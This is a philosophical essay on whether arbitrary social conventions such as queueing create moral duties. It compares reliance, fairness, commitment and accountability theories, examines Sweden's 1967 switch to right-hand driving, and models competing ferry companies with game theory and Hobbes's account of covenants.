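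Murphy is a conventionalist about promises. Like Hume, he thinks their moral importance comes from the value of the social practice, and he accepts the awkward consequence that the duty to keep a promise is not really owed to the person who received it. But he denies that the value of a practice is enough to turn its rules into moral rules. A good practice gives people reason to welcome and support it, and perhaps to call rule-breakers to account. On that view, Nina would have a duty to ask only if going ahead without asking weakened the queue.

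Some philosophers defend the inference from "it would be good" to "it is so", at least in ethics. Thomas Nagel, developing an idea of Frances Kamm's, suggested that a world in which people have rights is better in itself than one in which they don't, and that this may be a reason to think they have them. He conceded that this kind of argument could not prove that there is an afterlife. Murphy replies that he can't separate the judgment that it would be better for human beings to be inviolable from the judgment that they are. Even if Nagel is right about the status of persons, it would take much further argument to extend his reasoning to conventions such as the order of service in a post office.

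The philosopher David Owens offers a more direct explanation. He thinks that people have an interest in rights and obligations for their own sake, which he calls a deontic interest, and that only socially recognised obligations can serve it. On his view, the rules of Italian family life bind Italians because Italians recognise them, and if nobody did, nobody could benefit from being bound by them. Something similar may be true in the post office. The man at the front can do Nina a kindness by giving her permission to go ahead, but only if she needs it.

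Monti agrees with Owens that triggering can't explain some family obligations, but he objects that Owens still infers that people are bound from the fact that it is good for them to be bound. The objection applies whether being bound is good in itself or only for its effects. Owens can avoid part of this difficulty because, according to Murphy, Owens does not think that an obligation implies a reason to comply. But then Nina could have an obligation to ask, and whether she should ask would still be an open question.

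### Other people's commitments

Gilbert thinks conventions bind people in much the way agreements do. On this theory, as Valentini describes it in *Respect for Persons and the Moral Force of Socially Constructed Norms*, a group has a social rule when its members are jointly committed to accepting a requirement. They become jointly committed when each expresses readiness to commit together with the others and all know this. Each member then has a right to every other member's conformity. Hume's rowers fit this theory well. Neither has promised anything, but if one stops rowing midstream without a word, the other can surely demand an explanation.

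The theory is less convincing for large groups. Valentini says that if someone in a queue accused her of violating a commitment they had all made together, she would not know what commitment the person meant. Gilbert's theory seems to give too many people a complaint. If everyone who upholds the custom of queueing is a party to the commitment, Nina has wronged the customers who stayed at home that day as well as the ten who were waiting. Gilbert thinks that even members of a criminal gang have obligations of joint commitment to one another, although moral demands outweigh them. She can say this because she doesn't regard these obligations as moral, so her theory leaves open whether Nina did anything morally wrong.

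Valentini appeals to people's individual commitments instead. On her account, a norm exists when enough people in some setting robustly intend a requirement to serve as a standard of behaviour there. Her argument has two premises:

1. People have a pro tanto duty to respect one another's commitments, provided that these are genuine and morally permissible.
2. Someone who breaks a norm fails to respect the commitments of the people who support it.

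People therefore have a pro tanto duty to follow a norm if its supporters' commitments are genuine and permissible. Everyday examples make premise 1 attractive. If my host is committed to keeping her flat hygienic, I should take off my shoes, and if my colleague goes to church in the morning, I should try to schedule our meeting for later.

Valentini's theory is most persuasive when a breach does no harm. In one example, a family on a campsite borrows your barbecue, pots and pans while you are out for the day. They put everything back, and you never notice. Nobody is worse off, and you have no disappointed expectations. A convention that allowed harmless borrowing would have been just as morally acceptable. Valentini argues that if the family did wrong, it must be because they broke the property norm that people actually have.

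The strength of the duty depends on how central the norm is to its supporters' lives. Valentini's father-in-law once stopped at a red light in a German village late at night, with nobody in sight. She thinks it would have been slightly wrong of him to drive on, but not in Naples, where she says no norm requires people to obey traffic signals. On her view Nina's wrong is also slight, since queueing is not central to many people's lives. Nina wrongs only the people in the line, because the norm gives each of them a place. Someone who stays seated while others stand for grace at an Oxford or Cambridge college wrongs no one in particular, because that norm gives nobody a right.

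By Monti's test, these duties are not genuinely conventional, because they result from applying a general duty of respect to facts about people's commitments. Nieswandt (2024), in *Must I Honor Your Convictions?*, doubts that this general duty exists. She imagines a neighbour who parades down the street every morning dressed only in the national flag, and who has asked everyone, by leaflet, to stand briefly to attention as he passes. His commitment is genuine and permissible, and standing would take little effort, but Nieswandt sees no duty to do so. If Valentini replies that only shared norms create duties, she has to explain why respect for people's agency does not extend to commitments that others don't share.

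Valentini could instead accept that the neighbour has a small claim. In her later book, *Morality and Socially Constructed Norms* (2023), she discusses a supposed duty to walk round another person's sandcastle, and most people probably would walk round it. But someone who tramples a sandcastle destroys what its builder made, while people who walk past the neighbour take nothing from him. This suggests the builder's loss explains at least part of the duty.

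The book adds the condition that respecting the commitment must not be too burdensome. Nieswandt thinks this is too vague to settle hard cases. Standing for a national anthem takes almost no effort, but a pacifist may feel that it betrays her principles, and the theory has no way to compare that burden with her neighbours' patriotism. The vagueness matters less in Nina's case, because asking would have taken her a few seconds.

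### Rules that belong to a practice

The legal philosopher Andrei Marmor starts from conventions that make up an activity, such as the rules of football. These rules define the game, regulate the players' conduct and help determine what counts as playing well. On his view, someone has a reason to follow such rules only if she has a reason to take part in the activity. This explains why the rule against handling the ball applies to footballers and not to other people in the park.

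Monti thinks it explains too little. A person may have only a slight reason to play football, and no duty to, but once she is playing she normally has a duty not to handle the ball. She also doesn't have to follow every rule to play, since only someone who is playing can commit a foul. Similarly, Nina may have good reason to take part in the queue, but she can take part for years and still break one of its rules one afternoon.

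Nieswandt's own conventionalist theory separates the justification of a practice from the justification of what people must do within it. Football has an offside rule because it makes the game livelier, but a player can't defend an offside goal by saying it would have livened up the match. Likewise, Nina's harmless queue-jumping may give the post office a reason to change its custom, but it does not show that she complied with the custom. Valentini objects that the two justifications can be the same. Drivers should stop at a red light because this reduces the risk to others, and that is also why there are traffic lights. Nieswandt replies that drivers would then have no reason to stop when there was no risk. But she also holds that the duties of footballers carry no moral weight, so we still need to know what makes the rules of a queue different from the rules of a game.

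Erin Taylor argues in *All Together Now* that people need a web of social institutions to enjoy many important goods, and that institutions work by giving people roles with norms attached. On her view, each norm is therefore presumptively binding, even if nobody has shown that the norm itself is necessary, unless following it has morally objectionable effects in typical cases. A particular statute in a reasonably just legal system is presumptively binding in the same way.

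The restriction to typical cases matters because a convention can't make an exception for every hidden motive or unusual circumstance. People can sustain a convention only if they can tell who is following it, and they learn what it requires from situations that come up regularly. Taylor compares seat-belt laws, which may be justified even though a belt occasionally harms someone. Likewise, Nina would still have a duty to ask despite having delayed nobody, though a fairly slight reason might outweigh it. Taylor uses the same point against Nozick, arguing that whether people have political obligations depends on the effects of real institutions, and that an invented broadcasting scheme provides no evidence about those effects.

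Murphy's objection applies here too. People who need institutions have reason to maintain them, but it does not follow that everyone must keep every acceptable rule even when breaking it would do no damage. Taylor can point out that people reason as if it followed. A woman visits a man in hospital because he is her friend, for example, without looking for a further principle. That is a reason to take the view seriously, but people can be mistaken about what their roles require.

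### Holding one another accountable

Monti's own theory begins with the demands people make of one another. Suppose I complained to Ann last month when her party ran past eight. By complaining, I implied that she was answerable to me for stopping on time. Monti then appeals to a Principle of Equal Standing, under which, if one person may appropriately demand something of another, the other may demand the same in return in relevantly similar circumstances. So when my own party runs late, I can't dismiss Ann's complaint without giving up the standing I claimed when I made mine. Monti concludes that, since I have no grounds to object, her demand is appropriate and I have an obligation to stop.

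In its full version, the theory has three conditions:

1. People hold one another accountable for doing something.
2. When they justify their demands, they appeal to the fact that they hold one another accountable for it. They may have other reasons too, but they treat this as a reason in its own right. "It's a rule of the building" is a short way of giving it.
3. It is valuable for them to be accountable to one another in this way.

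Condition 2 excludes demands that rest entirely on other reasons. If I stop Ann from beating her dog, I do not acquire a new duty to be kind to animals, because I already had one. Condition 3 excludes cruel conventions, whose supporters should withdraw their demands rather than comply with them.

A rule about balconies shows how conditions 1 and 3 work together. Suppose Ann tells me to keep flowers on my balcony, simply because it would be good if all the residents were accountable for doing so. I can agree that it would be good and still deny that I am accountable. Later the residents start to demand flowers of one another, and I join in. When my flowers die and Ann tells me to replace them, I can no longer deny that I am accountable to her. The value of the practice did not bind me by itself, but it does when combined with the demands I have made of others.

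Monti solves his puzzle in the same way, by rejecting the Reasons Only Assumption. Ann's demand is appropriate because I have made the same demand and our accountability is valuable, and neither fact counts in favour of growing flowers. Once her demand is appropriate, I have a reason to grow them, because respecting her includes doing what she may appropriately demand. Nina has probably objected to queue-jumpers herself. If so, and if it is valuable for customers to be accountable for asking first, she was obliged to ask even though her jump was harmless.

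The theory has to explain how such a practice could begin, since nobody is accountable until people hold one another accountable. Monti accepts that the first demands are not appropriate but thinks they can still be worth making, as invitations to build a useful practice. He also considers conventions that give people different duties. In the imaginary Quiet Valley, the upper and lower houses disturb each other with noise. By convention, the upper houses hold no parties at night and the lower ones hold none during the day. Susan, who lives in a lower house, complains about parties above her at night but has never asked anyone to avoid daytime parties. Monti suggests that her complaints still bind her to keep quiet during the day, because the value of each rule depends on the other.

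It is harder to accept that people who cannot fairly object to a demand are therefore bound by it. Suppose Ann and I have each scolded the other for hanging washing on the balcony, although neither of us had any right to. We would both be hypocrites to complain about the scolding, but that does not make it justified. Monti can reply that there is no value in our being accountable for washing. But even if there were, we could still ask how demands that began as inappropriate became appropriate once enough people had made them.

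A person who makes no demands is also a problem for the theory. Monti accepts that she has no genuinely conventional duties unless she engages with the others in some similar way, such as by showing that she is ready to hold them to the rule. He had objected to the reliance account because people seem to be bound even after they announce that they won't conform. But under his own account, a new tenant who announces on her first day that she will neither follow the building's rule nor invoke it against anyone also seems to have no conventional duty to follow it.

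### The regular customer and the newcomer

Suppose that Omar, who arrived in the country that morning, slips ahead instead of Nina. He understands the custom but has never benefited from it and does not intend to hold anyone else to it. Several of the theories imply a different verdict about him.

| Explanation | Nina, a regular customer | Omar, on his first day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliance | No duty, because nobody loses | No duty, because nobody loses |
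| Fairness, as Hart worded it | Unfair to those who waited | No duty until he benefits |
| Scanlon's established practices | Wrong | Wrong |
| Owens | Wrong if the rule serves a deontic interest | The same |
| Gilbert | Breaks a joint commitment | No breach unless he has joined it |
| Marmor | A reason to comply, but no duty | The same, if he has reason to take part |
| Valentini | Slightly wrong | Slightly wrong |
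| Taylor | Wrong, but easily outweighed | The same |
| Murphy | No duty unless the queue suffers | The same |
| Monti | Wrong if she has held others to the rule | No genuinely conventional duty yet |

Hart, Gilbert and Monti think a person's duty depends on what she has done or accepted, while Scanlon, Valentini and Taylor think it can be enough that she is in a place where the convention is in force. Most people would probably expect Omar to follow the custom once he understands it, which favours the second view. Valentini gives the most attention to visitors. She imagines a Japanese tourist in a German restaurant who feels uncomfortable about tipping because tipping is wrong at home. She thinks his commitments deserve respect too, but strangers can't learn one another's commitments one at a time, so she thinks it reasonable to follow local norms by default. She adds that others wrong him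 very slightly when they expect him to tip.

The reliance argument does better than its rivals when a breach is dangerous or expensive. Few drivers care deeply about the convention of keeping right, so Valentini needs a separate duty not to endanger people to explain why it is so much worse to drive on the left than to jump a queue. Reliance explains this directly, and the explanation applies to a driver who has just come off the ferry as well as to one who has used the road for years. It also explains why early notice can release someone, such as the friend who opted out of birthday presents, even if the others are as committed to the custom as before. The argument starts from a duty not to cause certain losses, which is easier to accept than a duty to honour other people's commitments or the claim that people are bound because it would be good if they were.

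The reliance argument does worse when nobody loses anything. If reliance were the only reason conventions bind, Nina and the family who borrowed the barbecue would have done nothing wrong, and a household in the flood village could stay at home whenever enough others were digging. The argument also makes it too easy to buy one's way out of a convention, as the artist tried to do, since his neighbours have lost nothing by relying on him. Above all, it gives no independent role to the demands people make of one another, so it can't explain why Ann's newest neighbour, who never expected her to stop at eight, might still be entitled to knock on her door at nine.

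## When an arbitrary convention fails to bind or stops binding

### Harmless breaches and rule-worship

A driver alone on a straight desert road can see for miles in both directions. If she drifts to the left for a minute, nobody is there to rely on her keeping right, so the reliance argument gives her no duty to do so, which seems correct. She does have that duty at a blind bend, even if no car turns out to be coming, because she couldn't have known that. Under this argument, people are free of the duty only when they can tell in advance that breaching it will be harmless, and drivers on most roads can seldom tell.

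Nina saw that the man at the front of the queue was still searching his bag, so anyone who thinks she should have asked has to explain why the rule mattered on that occasion. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart used the term "rule-worship" for keeping a rule when breaking it would do more good. He was criticizing rule-utilitarianism, which judges acts by rules and rules by their consequences, but Christine Korsgaard later made the same charge against Hume.

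Dannenberg (2021), in *Everywhere Chimerical*, discusses Korsgaard's example of a lawyer who discovers a dead client's secret will. It leaves his fortune to a profligate nephew, superseding an earlier will that left the money to valuable medical research, and nobody else knows it exists. The lawyer would disapprove of herself if she destroyed it. But she has read Hume, and she believes that she disapproves of such acts because they generally tend to bring down the system of justice, whereas destroying this will would do only good. Korsgaard thinks the disapproval will then seem poorly grounded even to the lawyer, who would cure herself of it if she could.

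Most people would say this lawyer has some obligation to disclose the later will, but reliance does little to explain why. The nephew has made no plans around the will because he has never heard of it. The client may have counted on her to carry out his wishes, but it is unclear whether a dead man can still lose anything. The researchers may have hired staff because they expected the money, but their reliance, if it counted, would favour burning the later will.

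Dannenberg defends a Humean view on which obligations come from the rules of important social practices, and good people follow them out of something like reverence. The first reply to Korsgaard uses Rawls's distinction between two conceptions of rules. On the "summary conception", a rule is a shortcut that generalises from similar cases, so it makes sense to drop it in an obvious exception. On the "practice conception", people defer to the rule because some activities are possible only if they do. If everyone kept promises only when that did the most good, nobody could give reliable assurances. The lawyer can likewise think of property as a practice that makes people trustworthy when they would otherwise compete fiercely for scarce goods.

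Clients can depend on lawyers only if lawyers don't reconsider the merits of every will. That is a good reason to want lawyers who would never think of burning one, but it doesn't show that a lawyer who secretly burns a will has wronged somebody who relied on her. Murphy likewise found that the value of a practice doesn't establish a duty to keep its rules.

The second reply concedes more to Korsgaard. Dannenberg thinks the lawyer already knows she has an obligation and is asking whether to violate it for people whose lives the research might save. No higher principle settles this for her. Dannenberg would probably disclose the will, but doubts that the families of those who died as a result would have to accept that decision. Someone who agonises over this is hardly worshipping a rule. On this view Nina, too, breached a real obligation, though reliance cannot explain it.

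### Reliance on an unjust convention

Suppose slaveholders on both banks of a river have a convention of returning people who escape from the other side. Captors take them to the ferry landing, although the courthouse would work as well. A slaveholder on the east bank employs few guards because he counts on this arrangement. One night a farmer on the west bank finds a woman who escaped from that slaveholder hiding in his barn. The farmer has returned people before, which helped make it accurate for the slaveholder to expect returns. The slaveholder stands to lose a lot of money, and the farmer can't afford to compensate him.

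The farmer has no duty to return her to the slaveholder, not even one that her freedom outweighs. When a duty is outweighed, the person who had it usually still owes something. Someone who breaks a promise because of an emergency, for instance, should at least explain. The farmer doesn't owe the slaveholder an apology, an explanation or a contribution to the cost of guards.

The better view is that the slaveholder's reliance was never reasonable in the sense premise 1 of the reliance argument requires. Nobody is justified in making plans that depend on others helping him wrong a third person, however accurately he predicts that they will help. The farmer's past conduct does give him obligations, but he owes them to the people he sent back.

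Valentini and Monti exclude such conventions too, by requiring that people's commitments be permissible or that their accountability be valuable. Dannenberg's view has more trouble excluding them because, on that view, people are bound by a significant practice if they sincerely and earnestly regard themselves as bound. Critics can still attack the practice's rationale, for example by arguing that the rationale for marriage promises rests on an outdated view of the sexes or is even sinister. Successful criticism begins to "unbind" people by eroding their devotion, but it doesn't show that they were never bound.

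This answers the complaint that the view just protects the status quo, but it seems to give the wrong result about Huckleberry Finn. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck sincerely believes it is wrong to help Jim escape from slavery, but he decides to do it anyway. He has not been disillusioned with slavery, so on this view he seems to have had an obligation to give Jim up, which he was right to break. Dannenberg could reply that human flourishing does not depend on slavery, and admits in a footnote that the approach must make room for "progress" and "reform" without appealing to a further standard of ethical correctness. The reliance argument has such a standard, since premise 1 is meant to hold whatever conventions exist. It implies that Huck owed Jim's owner nothing, regardless of how Huck felt.

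Innocent people can also rely on an unfair scheme. In a dry valley, the upper farms customarily fill their ditches first and the lower farms take what is left, which in bad years is almost nothing. The farms could have taken turns. Rosa bought an upper farm ten years ago, at a price that reflected its first claim on the water, and planted almond trees. She didn't make the custom, and nobody told her it might change. Growing almonds isn't wrong, so unlike the slaveholder, she has a claim to some protection.

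But Rosa's claim is stronger against the other upper farmers, who upheld the custom and profited from it, than against the lower farmers, who complied because they had no choice. On Dougherty's account, oppressed people don't waive their claims by accepting a custom. Similarly, the lower farmers didn't invite Rosa's reliance by complying. She can fairly ask the upper farmers, or the district as a whole, for a few seasons' notice and some help replacing her trees, but she can't ask the lower farms to stay dry for the life of the orchard. Even so, a lower farmer might wrong her by opening a sluice without warning in the week before harvest, if waiting a week would have saved her crop and done him little harm.

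### A better scheme that nobody can adopt alone

Some schemes treat everyone fairly but are worse than an alternative. Suppose the present scheme is worth 10 a year to each person, another would be worth 12, and each person would lose 5 once by changing. The extra 2 a year would make up for that loss after two and a half years. Over ten years, each person gets 100 if everyone stays and 115 if everyone changes.

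No one can get the 115 by changing alone. Suppose, for simplicity, that what a person gets from a scheme is proportional to the share of other people who follow it. Someone who changes alone pays 5, gives up 10 a year and receives nothing. If she expects a share *p* of the others to follow the new scheme throughout the ten years, her expected payoffs are:

- changing: 120*p* − 5
- staying: 100 × (1 − *p*)

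Changing to the new scheme is better only if more than about 48 per cent of the others also change. Everyone may prefer the new scheme, and know that everyone else does, and still keep to the old one because no one expects that many others to change.

A partial change can leave everybody worse off. If 40 per cent of people move, those who stay get 6 a year instead of 10, and those who move get 4.8. Those who stay lose that 4 a year because the others stopped doing what they were relied on to do. If the convention is about which side of the road to drive on, they might be killed. Ferreira compares this kind of uncertainty to a contagion, because people who can't tell what others will do can't tell what they should do themselves.

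So everyone can have an obligation to change together even though each person ought to keep to the old scheme until they do. In the meantime, individuals should support the change, help to agree a date and pay their share of the cost, much as the villagers should have attended the meeting before anyone had a duty to dig.

Some people would lose from the change even if the average person gained. Someone who plans to leave the community after a year would get 7 with the change instead of 10. The cost may also fall on only a few people. In a community of a hundred, the change costs 500 in total. If ten people pay all of it, each pays 50 and takes twenty-five years to recover it, while the other ninety gain from the first day. Unless the others share the cost, those ten have good reason to resist a change that would benefit the community as a whole.

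### Sweden's change to the right

Swedes drove on the left until 3 September 1967. An ordinance of 1734 already required travellers who met on the road to give way to the left. By the 1960s, though, left and right were no longer equally good. The rest of the European mainland drove on the right, and Baldwin's *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving* reports that 1.5 million vehicles crossed the Swedish frontier in 1955 and that officials expected at least ten times as many in 1970. Most Swedish cars also had the steering wheel on the left, which put the driver beside the kerb and made it harder to see past the car in front.

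In Sweden's advisory referendum of 1955, 82.9 per cent voted to keep driving on the left and 15.5 per cent voted to switch to the right, on a turnout of about 53 per cent. Parliament nevertheless voted for the right in May 1963, by almost six to one, and the government later fixed the date. Voters who preferred the left may have had a political grievance. But their reliance on the old rule entitled them only to protection during the change, since the rule's value to them was that it kept everyone on the same side.

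A national commission spent the next few years preparing. It had new signs put up early and covered, and had white road markings painted while the old yellow ones were still in force. Drivers were to follow the yellow markings until the day of the changeover and the white ones afterwards. The commission decided against letting drivers practise beforehand because, in simulations, those who switched to the right and then back to the left made more mistakes than those who had never switched.

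On the night of the switch, according to The Local's *The day Sweden switched to driving on the right* (2017), the authorities banned all non-essential traffic from one o'clock until six. Shortly before five, the remaining vehicles stopped, crossed slowly to the other side and stopped again. At five, the radio announced that Sweden now drove on the right. Speed limits were lower for the first weeks, and nearly 150,000 volunteers stood at busy crossings to remind pedestrians of the change.

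Baldwin puts the cost at over 600 million kronor, then about $120 million, or 5 per cent of what Sweden spent on motor transport in a year. More than half went on converting buses, trams and other vehicles. The government recovered almost all of the money through a special tax of 20 to 75 kronor on each vehicle. Owners had to buy only new headlamps themselves.

Fatal accidents in September and October 1967 fell to half the number in the same months of 1966, according to FIA's *Motormännens Riksförbund (M) celebrates 50 years of driving on the right*, though many people had predicted carnage. Baldwin found that total accidents in those two months were about average, and that injuries to cyclists and moped riders were above average in the first few weeks. MoneyWeek's *Sweden switches to driving on right-hand side of the road* adds that insurance claims dropped by 40 per cent and took two years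 to return to their previous level. Annual road deaths fell from 1,313 in 1966 to 1,077 in 1967, then rose to 1,262 in 1968 and 1,307 in 1970, according to the official Swedish statistics in Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2014* (2015).

Because the fall faded so quickly, it was probably due more to nervous drivers and low speed limits than to driving on the right. Roesel (2017), in *The causal effect of wrong-hand drive vehicles on road safety*, looked for the lasting effect by matching Sweden with other European countries after 1967, when all of them drove on the right in left-hand-drive cars, and comparing their records before that year. Roesel estimates that the change cut the risk of accidents, injuries and deaths by about 30 per cent, and that an earlier change would have saved more than 4,000 lives between 1953 and 1966.

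The return to 1,307 deaths doesn't refute this, because growing traffic can raise deaths even when each journey is safer. The later decline doesn't support it either, because deaths peaked around 1970 in many highly motorised countries, as Brüde and Elvik note in *The turning point in the number of traffic fatalities*. Roesel's figure depends on how well the comparison countries stand in for Sweden, but the evidence that a well-prepared change need not cause a large rise in deaths doesn't depend on that comparison.

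### What people owe when they change a scheme

Under premise 4 of the reliance argument, people who want to end a scheme can meet their duty by finding another way to protect those who rely on it. A household can do little more than warn its neighbours and pay for their spades, but a government can do much more.

An authority that changes a convention should give notice early enough for people to change their plans. Swedes had more than three years to prepare for driving on the right. Buses were the most expensive problem, because their doors would be on the wrong side after the switch. The long notice let operators absorb much of the potential loss through ordinary replacement. They bought 4,020 new buses, but more than half of these replaced vehicles that were due to retire anyway, and only about 1,000 buses left service a year or more early.

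People also need time to adjust, because some reliance is reflexive and persists after they learn of the change. Before Sweden switched to driving on the right, 70 per cent of pedestrians in a photographic study looked right before stepping off the kerb and 15 per cent looked left. Nearly two months after the switch, about twice as many pedestrians as before were looking the wrong way first, and the average driver had gone back to the left at least once, although they all knew the new rule. The authorities therefore owed them help after the switch as well as information before it, and the volunteers and lower speed limits provided some of that help.

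A common date for changing a convention matters when mixing the old and new is dangerous. If buses had moved to the right on Monday and cars on Friday, people would have died in between. The old and new road markings could overlap for months, because drivers could ignore white lines while they followed yellow ones. Friends who are giving up birthday presents can also stop one at a time.

Once people have planned around a date, moving it can wrong them too. In February 1967 a member of parliament proposed delaying Sweden's switch to right-hand traffic by two years. Tredje lagutskottet's *Utlåtande i anledning av väckt motion om uppskov med övergången till högertrafik* (1967), a parliamentary committee's response, advised against it. The commission had estimated that a delay would cost at least 100 million kronor. Operators had ordered about 2,000 buses that could run only in right-hand traffic,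 and keeping 1,550 of them idle for two years would cost more than 55 million. The commission was defending its own timetable, so its estimate may have been too high. But operators did order the buses, and they did so before anyone in Sweden had to drive on the right, relying on the announcement because there was no practice yet.

Compensation is due when some people, even with notice and time to adjust, face unavoidable losses much larger than other people's. The Swedish commission agreed with the bus companies on what it would pay them, and the vehicle tax spread the cost among road users, who stood to gain from the change. A company that in 1966 bought buses with doors only on the left would have had a much weaker claim, because it knew the change was coming. Slaveholders have no claim at all. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies, Parliament compensated the slaveholders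 and not the people they had enslaved. The payment may have been necessary to pass abolition, but that would not mean the slaveholders were owed it.

Someone who withdraws from a scheme on her own has the same duties on a smaller scale. She can't usually set a common date, and if rivals gain by leaving first, she may be unable to give much notice without putting herself at a disadvantage. She should at least tell the others as soon as she decides.

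### How long reliance entrenches a rule

Swedish experts were already saying in 1929 that the country would eventually have to switch to driving on the right. Proposals in parliament failed in 1941, 1943 and 1945. The estimated cost of switching rose from 16 million kronor in 1943 to 27 million in 1946, 215 million in 1959 and over 600 million by 1967. Inflation accounts for some of the increase, but Swedes were also buying more vehicles and building more junctions for left-hand traffic. Opponents could truthfully say each time that a change would upset settled arrangements, and each delay strengthened that argument.

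Reliance can entrench an inefficient rule in this way. If the one-off cost in the earlier example rises from 5 to 25, the extra 2 a year no longer covers it within ten years. A community that plans only ten years ahead may then be right to keep the worse scheme, and its members have the same duties under it as before. Over more than twelve and a half years, the gains from changing would exceed the cost, and this reason for keeping the scheme would no longer hold.

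The same calculation is misleading when the rule is unfair, because the people who would lose from changing it are not the people who suffer while it lasts. The lower farmers' claim to water doesn't weaken each time someone upstream plants another almond tree. If it did, the upper farmers could make their advantage permanent by planting more trees.

It therefore matters when people relied on the convention. An upper farmer who plants after the lower farmers have publicly demanded a fair share takes a known risk, as John did when he cancelled his taxi on Harry's advice. Reformers can limit the problem by announcing a change early, even if they can't carry it out for years. After 1963, Swedish authorities tried not to install traffic signals that they would soon have to alter. Rosa planted before anyone had objected, so she keeps her claim to notice and help, but it shrinks as her trees age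 and she recovers what she spent on them.

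## How competition changes the argument

A driver who expects everyone else to keep right does best by keeping right too. She gives up almost nothing by doing her duty, and others can count on her even if they doubt her character, because she doesn't want to crash. Self-interest may not support a scheme among competitors in this way, since each might do best by being the only one to abandon it.

Suppose two companies run ferries to an island, and both follow a norm of staying in port when the wind at the harbour is above 40 knots. A limit of 38 or 42 would have worked about as well. At the start of each season, each company decides whether to keep the norm, without knowing what the other will do. If both keep it, each earns 3. If both drop it, accidents and damaged boats leave each with 1. If only one keeps it, that company loses its customers to the other and earns 0.

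The payoff from dropping the norm alone depends on who the passengers are. On one crossing most are holidaymakers, and even one company sailing in gales frightens many of them away from the island. That company takes the remaining trade, which is worth only 2. On another crossing most passengers are islanders who have to travel, and the only company sailing in gales earns 4.

| A company's earnings | If the other keeps the norm | If the other drops it |
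| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps the norm | 3 | 0 |
| Drops it, with holidaymakers | 2 | 1 |
| Drops it, with islanders | 4 | 1 |

Let *p* be the probability, in one company's estimate, that the other will keep the norm. With holidaymakers, its expected earnings are:

- keeping the norm: *p* × 3 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = 3*p*
- dropping it: *p* × 2 + (1 − *p*) × 1 = 1 + *p*

Keeping is better when 3*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, that is, when *p* is greater than one half. As in the driving game, each company only has to think that the other is more likely than not to conform.

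With islanders, a company that drops the norm can expect to earn *p* × 4 + (1 − *p*) × 1 = 1 + 3*p*. This is always 1 more than the 3*p* it would earn by keeping the norm, so it earns more by dropping the norm whatever the other company does. If both drop it, each earns 1, but each would have earned 3 if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Drivers choose between two equally good rules, but in both crossings the companies choose between having a storm limit and having none, and having one is worth 2 more to each of them. So having a limit isn't arbitrary, although setting it at 40 knots is. A limit of 42 would have worked just as well, but that doesn't justify sailing in winds of 60.

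### Playing the game again

The two companies will probably face each other again next season. Suppose each keeps the norm until the other drops it, then drops it for good. Let *d* be the chance, after any season, that there will be another. The expected number of later seasons is then *d* + *d*² + *d*³ + … = *d*/(1 − *d*).

On the islanders' crossing, a company that drops the norm immediately gains 1, earning 4 instead of 3, but then loses 2 in every later season, earning 1 instead of 3. Keeping the norm is at least as good when 2*d*/(1 − *d*) is at least 1, so *d* must be at least one third.

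Repetition makes the norm possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each company expects the other to sail in every storm, each still does best by sailing too. As in the holidaymakers' game, what each should do depends on what it expects of the other. When *d* is one half, for example, a company that starts by keeping the norm can expect 6 in total if the other does the same and 1 if the other always sails. A company that always sails can expect 5 if the other starts by keeping the norm and 2 if the other also always sails. Keeping the norm is again better when the other company is more likely than not to keep it.

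The calculation also assumes that each company notices what the other does. Anyone on the quay can see a ferry leave in a gale, but suppose the norm is to inspect the hull every Monday, and a rival has only a chance *q* of finding out about missed inspections. With the same earnings as before, a company that skips inspections for one season gains 1 for certain and loses 2 in each later season if the rival finds out. For retaliation to support the norm, the chance of another season, *d*, must now be at least 1/(1 + 2*q*). If the rival discovers one breach in four, *d* has to be at least two thirds, and if it discovers one in ten, at least five sixths. If it never discovers any, retaliation can't support the norm at all. Much of the safety work that firms do, including the testing that AI developers pledge to carry out, is similarly hard for rivals to observe.

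None of this cancels an obligation. A borrower who would rather spend the money on a holiday still owes it, and a ferry company that could earn 4 instead of 3 is still bound too. But the temptation matters because each company knows the other feels it. A driver rarely has to wonder whether the oncoming car will keep right, while a ferry company has good reason to wonder about its rival. What it may do in response to that doubt is a harder question than whether it may give in to temptation.

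### Going first without assurance

Thomas Hobbes, in *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), discussed agreements in which one party has to act before the other. He called an agreement a covenant when at least one party is trusted to do its part later. If neither party has acted yet and no power exists to enforce the covenant, Hobbes thought it becomes void "upon any reasonable suspicion", because whoever goes first has no assurance that the other will follow, and so may be betraying himself to an enemy. Under a government that punishes breach, this fear is no longer reasonable, and the party who agreed to go first must do so.

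Suppose each ferry company has an old boat that is unsafe in any weather, and they agree that the first will scrap its boat in March and the second in April. In a place without courts, Hobbes would let the first company refuse if it saw its rival repainting the old boat for the summer, but not if it had only been thinking about how greedy ferry companies are. He thought the fear had to come from some new fact, since whatever didn't stop a person from promising shouldn't excuse him from performing. For the same reason, in the following chapter, *Of Other Laws of Nature*, he rejected an exception for dealings with people who habitually break their covenants. A company that knew its rival's reputation when it made the agreement can't use that reputation as a reason to keep its boat.

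Once the first company has scrapped its boat, the second has no such excuse. Hobbes defended this view against a character he called the fool, who thinks it reasonable to break a covenant whenever doing so benefits him. He replied that nobody can survive alone, and that a known covenant-breaker can't count on his allies making the mistake of keeping him. This is close to the reasoning behind permanent retaliation.

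But the fool had a stronger case in mind, in which the prize is so large that the winner need not fear anyone afterwards. Hobbes's example was a kingdom. For a ferry company, the prize might be the whole crossing, if sailing in storms for a single season would bankrupt its rival and leave it unable to retaliate. Hobbes answered that nobody can reasonably expect to succeed this way, and that anyone who does succeed teaches others to try the same thing. His answer depends partly on the odds, which an ambitious company might dispute, but the reliance argument does not. The first company has given up a boat because the second led it to expect the same in return, so it has a complaint even if the second company succeeds.

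Hobbes also held that the laws of nature bind people even when they lack assurance that others will comply. The laws always require people to want them to take effect, but don't always require them to act. Someone who kept all his promises where nobody else did would "make himself a prey to others". However, anyone who has enough security that others will comply, and still refuses to, is choosing war. A ferry company that doesn't trust its rival should therefore try to create grounds for trust. It could propose a shared inspector, or ask the harbour master to publish a record of every sailing.

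The excuse for not complying first covers fewer cases than a company under pressure may think. Hobbes was thinking of people who might be killed, whereas most businesses that comply while a competitor does not will lose money. Businesses also operate under governments, which can often enforce an agreement or turn it into a regulation.

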